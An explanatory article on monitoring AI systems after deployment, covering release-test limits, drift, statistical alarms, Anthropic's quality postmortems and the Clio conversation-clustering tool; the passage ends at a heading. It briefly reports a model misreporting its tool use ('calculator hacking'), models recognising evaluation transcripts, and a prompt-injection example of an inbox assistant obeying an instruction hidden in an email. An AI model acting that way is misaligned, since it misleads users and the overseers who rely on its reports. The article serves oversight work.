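# Post-deployment monitoring for emerging AI failure modes

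## What post-deployment monitoring covers and why release tests are not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after it enters real use. It may be continuous, as when software scans every chatbot reply, or periodic, as when a hospital rechecks a diagnostic tool each quarter. Developers also test their systems before release, but some failures appear only once many people use a system for their own purposes.

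Many habits from monitoring ordinary software carry over to AI, but the tools carry over less well. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that existing software tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need. Their study, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. This definition covers the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not statistics on how fast AI is spreading through the economy. *Position*, a paper by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop on what information governments should collect, also includes the effects of AI on society.

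A failure mode is a distinct way a system goes wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, called "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A failure mode is emerging if nobody knew of it, or nobody tracked it, when the system came out.

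An incident is an occurrence of a failure mode, in which a deployed system caused harm or behaved outside its intended bounds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many as an open problem. Definitions also differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes them, while the OECD counts only harm that happened. Laws that require companies to report incidents mostly use even narrower categories.

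### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide the field into six categories. The table gives the question behind each one and an invented example.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A shop's chatbot gave the right refund period in spring and gives the wrong one in autumn. |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Replies that used to take two seconds take twenty on Monday mornings. |
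| Human factors | Is the system clear to the people who use it, and is its output good? | Office staff stop checking an assistant's sums because the answers sound certain. |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | A stranger hides an instruction in an email, and an assistant that sorts the inbox carries it out. |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws, standards and policies? | A bank's assistant leaves out a warning that the law requires. |
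| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people's lives more widely? | Pupils across a country use the same AI tutor and begin to write alike. |

The categories overlap. A wrong refund period is a functionality fault, and in a country with strict consumer law it is also a compliance fault.

The six categories came from a literature review and workshops. The team drafted categories from 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 invited outsiders and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. The study elsewhere puts the total at over 250. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations are based on notes and chat logs.

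The main finding is that the field lacks validated methods and a common vocabulary. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked who should do the monitoring, how often, and what to do about an anomaly. This is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but weaker evidence of how well monitoring works, since the team measured no monitoring system in operation. Sidhu and colleagues, who compared regulations and incident databases instead of running workshops, similarly count the lack of standardised requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap.

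### Why tests before release miss failures

A language model normally chooses its next word partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. This variation matters most for agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve set-ups, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a single set-up, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best run and the worst. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the spread, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduce small differences. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try and 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% on all five. Most published tests run each task once and so report something like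 the 34.4% figure, although a customer who needs the same job done every day should care more about the 15.5%.

Some variation between an agent's runs is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The final wording matched exactly in under 5% of comparisons. The choice and order of tools was much more consistent, with a mean similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for the details passed to those tools. Only changes in the tool sequence were associated with failure. Agents got 90.2% of runs right where the sequence was steady and 61.2% elsewhere. The models are well behind current ones and the tools were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for newer agents.

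Release tests can also miss rare failures because they cover far fewer conversations than the deployed product handles. If a failure has probability p in any one conversation, the expected number of failures over Q conversations is Q × p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this approximation to estimate operating risk from test results. The chance that a test of m conversations catches the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching the failure, while a product with ten million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases daily. Both formulas treat conversations as independent, which is wrong when, for example, users share a trick that works.

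In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They try to bridge this gap by estimating the probability that each test prompt draws out a given bad behaviour, then extrapolating how the highest of those probabilities grow as prompts are added. Going from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse stayed within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method is useful, but it assumes that test prompts resemble real ones.

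Release tests are usually not enough. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, say that standard test suites are too narrow and lean towards prompts chosen to be difficult. Models can also recognise these tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This makes good test results harder to trust, although recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one.

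Their remedy is to replay real conversations that users had with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the failures, and after release the team runs the same count on live conversations. Across several GPT-5 releases, for failures whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts on the same categories. The rates themselves were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team suspects the error came from a mismatch between the replay software and the live product, which it has since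 corrected.

Measuring again after release revealed that error. The replay also uses logs from an earlier deployment, so the most realistic release test in this literature depends on monitoring. A replay of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Finally, a system does not stay the same after it passes its release tests. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or performance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) attributes drift to users who change their behaviour in response to a system and to unplanned uses, with Microsoft's 2016 Tay chatbot as an example. Developers also change products on purpose. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more during the life of one GPT-5 model than between that model and the next, although the largest changes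 came with new models. They caution that OpenAI was updating the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation, during the same period. These updates make the models harder to compare, but the distinction matters little to users because the product they were using had changed either way.

### Who can see what

No single party sees enough to do all of this monitoring alone. Vadlamani and colleagues group the monitoring parties by their level of access. A developer's staff can inspect the model's internals and training data ("white-box" access). Outside auditors under contract usually get part of that access. Independent researchers and users can send inputs to the model and read its outputs ("black-box" access).

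The developer has the widest view of how a model behaves in use. It can count a failure across millions of conversations and often read the model's written reasoning, but its view is still incomplete. The OpenAI replay study excluded business accounts, coding-tool traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, users who had not agreed to the use of their data, and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build on the model. A developer may also see that its model gave bad advice without learning whether anyone followed it.

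The company that builds a product on someone else's model, often called the deployer, is closer to the consequences because it knows its customers and gets their complaints. But it has much less insight into how the model works, and participants in the NIST workshops described the difficulty of keeping up with rapid releases from vendors. Developers, in turn, often do not know how people are using their model unless the deployer tells them, and privacy promises to business customers can prevent that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that limited information sharing along this chain makes it hard to determine which risks are most likely or most serious. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download and run, there may be no central logs.

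Although users see very little of the system, they see a lot of the outcome. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people were not necessarily customers, but the figure shows how much automatic detection can miss. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling individual accounts, because each person affected by a pattern may be unable to see it. This works only if people know they can report and find it worth the trouble.

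Outside researchers have only public data. To test how much this limits their forecasts, Williams and colleagues repeated their replay with WildChat, an open collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private logs. Old public data is therefore a usable substitute for private logs of ordinary chat, at least for OpenAI's models, but nobody has shown the same for agents. Company disclosures do not supply the missing data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers out of 100 on what they publish, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, with usage and impact after release among the most opaque areas. The index also changed its questions that year, so harder questions may explain part of the fall.

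### Lasting weaknesses and public embarrassments

After a failure, an organisation needs to know whether the failure will happen again and do harm. It will also want to know whether the public noticed. It is easy to mistake the answer to one question for the answer to the other.

A systemic vulnerability is a weakness in the model, the product or the process around it that will keep producing failures until someone removes the cause. (The term is unrelated to "systemic risk" in EU law.) A reputational incident is an incident that mainly affects the organisation's public standing, because the failure is rare or does little harm. One episode can involve both, since a vulnerability is a weakness and an incident is an event. Suppose an airline's chatbot invents a discount, the airline honours it, and the customer's screenshot spreads. This is a reputational incident because the mockery hurts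 the airline more than the lost money. If the chatbot invents a discount whenever someone mentions a student card, the screenshot is also the first sign of a systemic vulnerability. A payroll assistant that misreads one payslip in 500 could do harm for months without any press coverage.

Publicity can start an inquiry without settling it. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, under which a given score should mean the same thing for each group. Although the dispute was widely known, whether the tool had a lasting fault still depended on which definition of fairness one accepted.

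This pair of terms is a working distinction. It does not appear in any of the incident definitions or classification schemes that Sidhu and colleagues compare, and NIST AI 800-4 does not define it. Existing schemes mostly sort incidents by cause or by type of harm, and one common definition does not make this distinction. AIAAIC, another public repository, describes an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes a harmful failure that nobody has heard of. A participant in the NIST workshops similarly complained that incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage.

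## Tracking known problems with metrics and alarms

Once an organisation has named a failure mode, it can count how often the failure occurs. Most teams that do this follow some version of the same loop: they choose a measure, record its normal level, sample the traffic, score the sample, test whether the level has changed and raise an alarm if it has. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes this as statistical process control, the set of methods that factories use to notice when a production line starts to go wrong. On this view, monitoring a deployed model is mainly about detecting changes in its behaviour rather than judging individual answers. The article is a proposal without experiments, but hospitals and online platforms already use parts of the loop.

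### Choosing a measure and a baseline

For the shop's chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund period, a natural measure is the share of refund conversations that contain a wrong period, which staff can check against the shop's policy. In other cases, teams learn the right answer late or never. A bank may wait months to learn whether a model was right to expect a borrower to default. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that teams in such cases track changes in the inputs or in the model's predictions instead. These substitutes are easy to track, but they can change when nothing is wrong.

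An average over all tasks can also hide a fault. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host the same freely available models by sending them the same test questions. One company's copy of Llama 3.3 70B was close to the others on general knowledge but far worse on multi-step reasoning. A customer who tracked only the knowledge score would have noticed very little. Tracking each task, product version and customer group separately solves this problem, but leaves fewer conversations behind each figure.

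The baseline is the level of the measure while the system is working acceptably. It should come from live traffic where possible, because estimates from release tests can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's replay estimate was for calculator hacking. Baselines can also go out of date. He et al. repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest host that met their quality and availability standards had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases by the first repeat, and in 2 of 18 between the first repeat and the second. Most of these changes happened because hosts went offline, recovered or limited traffic, but a few came from a silent loss of quality.

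*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers tend to use personal judgement to set alert rules, such as a warning when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. The reasoning behind a rule may exist only in a Slack conversation, so the next team has to work it out again.

### Sampling and scoring conversations

Few organisations can have people read every conversation, so most review a sample. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but if the failure is rare, the sample will contain few examples of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a working system that uses a machine-learning model to help choose items, then weights them so that the sample represents all content. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, so the system's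 dashboards show an "effective sample size", which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For example, a sample of nine items with a weight of 1 and one item with a weight of 10 has an effective sample size of about 3.3.

A classifier then sorts the sampled conversations into failures and non-failures. It may be a simple rule, a small trained model, or an AI judge (a language model that reads and grades the outputs). Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-failures it flags.

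When a failure is rare, even a good classifier's flags are usually wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains the failure, the classifier's sensitivity is 90%, and its false positive rate is 1%. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 contain the failure, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones, so only 900 of its 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are right.

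*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, reports the same problem. If 2% of references are faulty, only 4.0% of the entries GPT-5.1 flags are real errors, or about 24 false alarms for each true one. Anyone who acts on individual flags, for example by suspending users, needs a second check first.

A team that only wants the overall failure rate can still get it from these flags. The flagged rate combines correct flags and mistakes:

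flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, the flagged rate is 1.089%, and (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the original rate of one in 1,000. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for AI judges, with the two error rates estimated from examples whose true labels are known.

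When failures are rare, small errors in the estimated false positive rate can badly distort the corrected failure rate. If the team in the example believes the false positive rate is 1% but it is really 1.1%, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.21%, more than twice the truth. If it is really 0.9%, the formula gives a failure rate slightly below zero. The content study likewise finds that false positives, not missed cases, cause most of the error for rare violations. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the example the false positive rate is over nine tenths of the measured rate.

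When a classifier misses most failures, a reading near zero is almost no evidence that the system is working. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about one in five types of defect in AI agents handling customer transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained defects, and no formula can recover a failure rate from zero flags.

### Testing for a change

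A two-sample drift test checks whether a recent sample differs from one taken in the baseline period by more than chance would normally produce. For a failure rate, the test compares two percentages. For a quantity such as reply length, a team can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of replies below each possible length in the two samples and measures the largest gap. Other tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, handle data with many dimensions, including the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

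Outsiders can run these tests too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 commercial model endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. Each check asked for a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. The test compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose files are public. The companies did not confirm what had happened. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The test is cheap to run and sensitive, but a change in these probabilities doesn't show that the answers got worse.

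Medicine has a particular need for formal statistical tests to monitor AI. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Clinicians who check a tool often do so by hand, at irregular intervals, and with average scores that can hide a decline in one group of patients. Patients may be harmed before clinicians notice the problem. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to use formal tests with known error rates, because regulators and other hospitals can reproduce them.

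Their procedure starts with the data. The mix of patients or equipment may have changed (covariate shift), the disease may have become more or less common (label shift), or the same signs may have come to mean something different, for instance after a change in clinical practice (concept drift). If a test finds a change, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, chosen in advance as the smallest drop that matters clinically. With M₀ for performance before release and M₁ for performance now, the hypotheses are:

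H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The tolerance matters because, with enough data, a test will detect differences too small to affect anyone. Finally, the hospital looks for which groups of patients the decline affects most. The proposal covers tools that predict or diagnose, not language models. Its main practical obstacle, as Dolin and colleagues acknowledge, is that a performance test needs confirmed diagnoses, which may be late, expensive or unavailable.

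Leest and colleagues caution that some shifts are harmless and some failures do not appear as shifts at all. In their example, a sudden drop in visits by younger users to a shop's website sets off a drift alert on a model that predicts which customers will leave. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed. The alert is the same in all three cases, but the right responses are, respectively, to wait, to retrain the model and to repair the feed. Teams that get many such alerts start to ignore them.

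The performance test that Dolin and colleagues propose partly answers this objection, since a harmless shift would not count as a failure. But a hospital that tests performance only after seeing a shift could miss a failure that leaves the data looking normal. For high-risk tools, it seems worth paying for some confirmed diagnoses on a fixed schedule as well.

All of these tests need enough data. To compare two failure rates, p₀ and p₁, the approximate number of conversations needed in each period is:

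n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 23,500, which gives about 24 failures before the rise and 47 after it. Smaller changes and rarer failures require much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million conversations per period, and detecting a doubling from one in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which measuring the rare failures of a model and its retrained version by simple counting would have taken a few hundred thousand runs.

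The figure of 23,500 holds only if scoring is perfect. With the classifier from the earlier example, doubling the true failure rate raises the flagged rate only from 1.089% to 1.178%, because most flags are false positives. Detecting that change takes about 222,000 conversations per period, even if the team knows the classifier's error rates exactly.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, studied records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during tests in California. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and Pony AI's varied about three times as much. After allowing for this extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish a slight apparent fall in Waymo's rate from no change. A team whose failures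 cluster to this degree needs two or three times as many conversations as the formula gives.

### Deciding when to raise an alarm

A team that tests only at the end of each period will be slow to detect a fault that began on the first day, but testing more often produces more false alarms. A team that tests one unchanged measure every day at the 5% level will get a false alarm about every 20 days, and a team with 100 such measures will get about five a day.

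The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, is a method for continuous checking that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score and updates it after every conversation:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

Here w_t is the log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better the latest result fits an unacceptable failure rate p₁ than the normal rate p₀. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give its two possible values:

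- log(p₁ / p₀) if the conversation is a failure
- log((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it is not

The score starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a long run of good results cannot build up a negative score that would delay a later alarm. The team raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold h.

With a normal rate of 0.1% and an unacceptable rate of 0.2%, each failure adds 0.693 to the score and each good conversation subtracts about 0.001, so it takes about 690 good conversations to cancel one failure. If h is 4.6, seven failures close together will set off the alarm. On average, the chart produces one false alarm per 390,000 conversations and detects a real doubling after about 10,000. Raising h to 6.9 reduces false alarms to roughly one per four million conversations, but detection takes about 16,000. These averages again assume perfect scoring and independent conversations.

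A team can also set h by simulation. Hubig and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of results at the normal failure rate and recorded the highest score in each. They then set h at the level that only 1% of these scores exceeded, to limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole sequence to 1%.

They also found that the method has little power at low volumes. In simulations of hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year, most of the charts were unlikely to detect a real decline within the year. At the smallest hospitals, most simulated declines set off no alarm. A small company whose chatbot has a few hundred conversations a month has much the same problem, and no choice of h will help much. It would probably do better to have someone read all the conversations.

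Pan and colleagues advise teams to choose between two-sample tests and continuous methods by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of delay. It also helps to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. Xie lists possible responses, including recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature.

### Anthropic's two postmortems

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of quality problems that its own tests missed. One of them, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), traces user complaints about worse answers to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The complaints began in early August 2025 but looked like normal variation at first, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent.

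From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The bug was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affecting less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

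Another bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain obvious syntax errors. The remaining bug was in the compiler, the software that turns the model's code into instructions for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The postmortem does not give the share of requests affected by these last two bugs.

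Anthropic's normal checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations they needed to study, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

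A bug like the first one is hard to find in an overall average. Suppose normal servers fail on 10% of requests and the wrong servers fail on 20% (both rates are invented). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. By the sample-size formula, detecting that increase takes about 2.2 million scored requests per period. A team that compares the two types of server directly needs only about 200 requests from each.

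Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a similar episode seven months later, involving three separate faults in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long periods of thinking could make the interface appear frozen. A separate change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working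 without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed repetition and odd decisions. Finally, a new instruction to keep replies short made the tool worse at coding.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 |
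| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In both years the faults affected different groups of users at different times, the complaints were hard to separate from normal variation, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find the causes. The 2026 faults were in the product around the model, not in the servers, and one was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the tool slightly less intelligent and much faster, but users preferred the more intelligent setting.

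The continuous tests promised in 2025 might not have caught the 2026 faults. A standard test is unlikely to leave a session idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. Several weeks of testing also found nothing wrong with the instruction to be brief. Anthropic detected a 3% drop only after running broader evaluations and removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more of its staff use the public version, and release risky changes gradually.

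Neither postmortem has figures showing whether detection is getting faster, and six faults are too few to reveal a trend. Anthropic lost some goodwill because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

### How often monitoring misses a failure

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how common such misses are. The dataset contains 36 incidents from public records, plus 14 composites based on anonymised company cases that Bajaj leaves out of the main count. In 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%), the failure was silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. Silent failures accounted for none of the four infrastructure failures, two of the four cases of model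 drift, four of the ten integration failures, eight of the thirteen safety and compliance failures, and all five evaluation failures. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for evaluation failures.

The 53% figure is not a good estimate for deployed systems in general. Bajaj drew the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press, which favour severe cases. A fault that a monitor catches and staff fix within the hour will rarely reach a court, so the dataset probably contains too few monitoring successes. It also leaves out every failure that nobody has noticed, which biases the figure in the other direction. Evaluation failures are silent by Bajaj's definition, and without the five in the dataset the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

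The labels are also uncertain because Bajaj assigned them alone. A second person classified 20 of the incidents and agreed on every one, but was given only the definitions of the six failure classes. Their agreement supports the class labels, but not the judgement that a failure was silent. The dataset's sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which dates from 1999 and was not a language model.

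Bajaj's distinction between two reasons for a miss is more useful than the percentage. Sometimes none of the available signals could have revealed the failure. In other cases a suitable check existed, such as a filter for personal data in a chatbot's replies, but nobody had installed it. Bajaj puts most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures in the second group.

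## Finding problems that nobody listed in advance

A metric can count only the failures that somebody has already named. To find others, an organisation can use software to sort conversations into groups and look for strange ones, have an AI judge diagnose conversations that seem to have gone wrong, or collect reports from users and outside researchers.

### Sorting conversations into groups

The best-documented sorting tool is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024. Clio uses Claude models to read conversations, so that most staff see only patterns and never individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

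1. Extract facets. A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its language, its length or what the user asked for. Ordinary code counts the turns, while a small model writes a short summary of the request and leaves out private details.
2. Group similar conversations. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The k-means algorithm then picks k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
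3. Describe the groups. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a description. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
4. Arrange the groups in a hierarchy, so that staff can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

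For example, in a public collection of chats, a user asked for a social media caption about video marketing for small businesses. Clio put the request in a group titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", inside a broader group on digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost roughly $49 at 2024 prices, so a company can afford to repeat the search often.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. They think Claude's tendency to avoid discussing these subjects and some overlap between the categories explain part of the drop. People who checked Clio's work on real conversations judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found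 that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there. These are good results, but they mostly concern the subject of a conversation, not whether the model behaved well in it.

An automated privacy auditor checked 5,000 conversations at each stage for details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. It found such details in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The auditor was a language model, but it was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

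Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated misuse. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic removed the network.

Anthropic also ran Clio at times when it expected surprises, such as the launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer and the months before the 2024 US elections. The election searches mostly found harmless uses, such as explaining the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit.

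The remaining use is to check existing classifiers. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's rating of how concerning the conversations were with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged them. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to possible classifier mistakes. The classifiers had flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation.

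Clio can find only patterns that its facets record. Calculator hacking, the GPT-5.1 fault that OpenAI measured at 35.2 cases per 100,000 conversations, would appear about 350 times in a sample of a million. A tool like Clio that grouped those conversations by the user's request would scatter the cases among homework, invoices and recipes. Staff would probably notice the fault only if they added a facet for what the model had done with its tools.

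Rarer failures may not form a group. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, far below a minimum group size of, say, 50. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, after a pilot that opened it to outside researchers. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team. The researchers received only descriptions and counts. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but had no other say in what the teams published.

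The pilot showed that the tool is sensitive to how a question is worded. A badly phrased question can put conversations in the wrong category, and the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams tested theirs on WildChat, the public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withdrew all answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected a wording error.

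Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against treating the groups as measurements of harm. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, however minor. The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic never validated the 2024 accuracy figures for questions about the model's behaviour. Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups.

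The appendix recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option, or filtering the conversations with a separate classifier first. It also advises researchers to use classifiers with fixed categories to estimate how common something is, and to use the groups to understand what it looks like. A worrying group therefore gives a monitoring team a reason to investigate, but the team still has to define the failure and count it separately.

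### How much privacy costs

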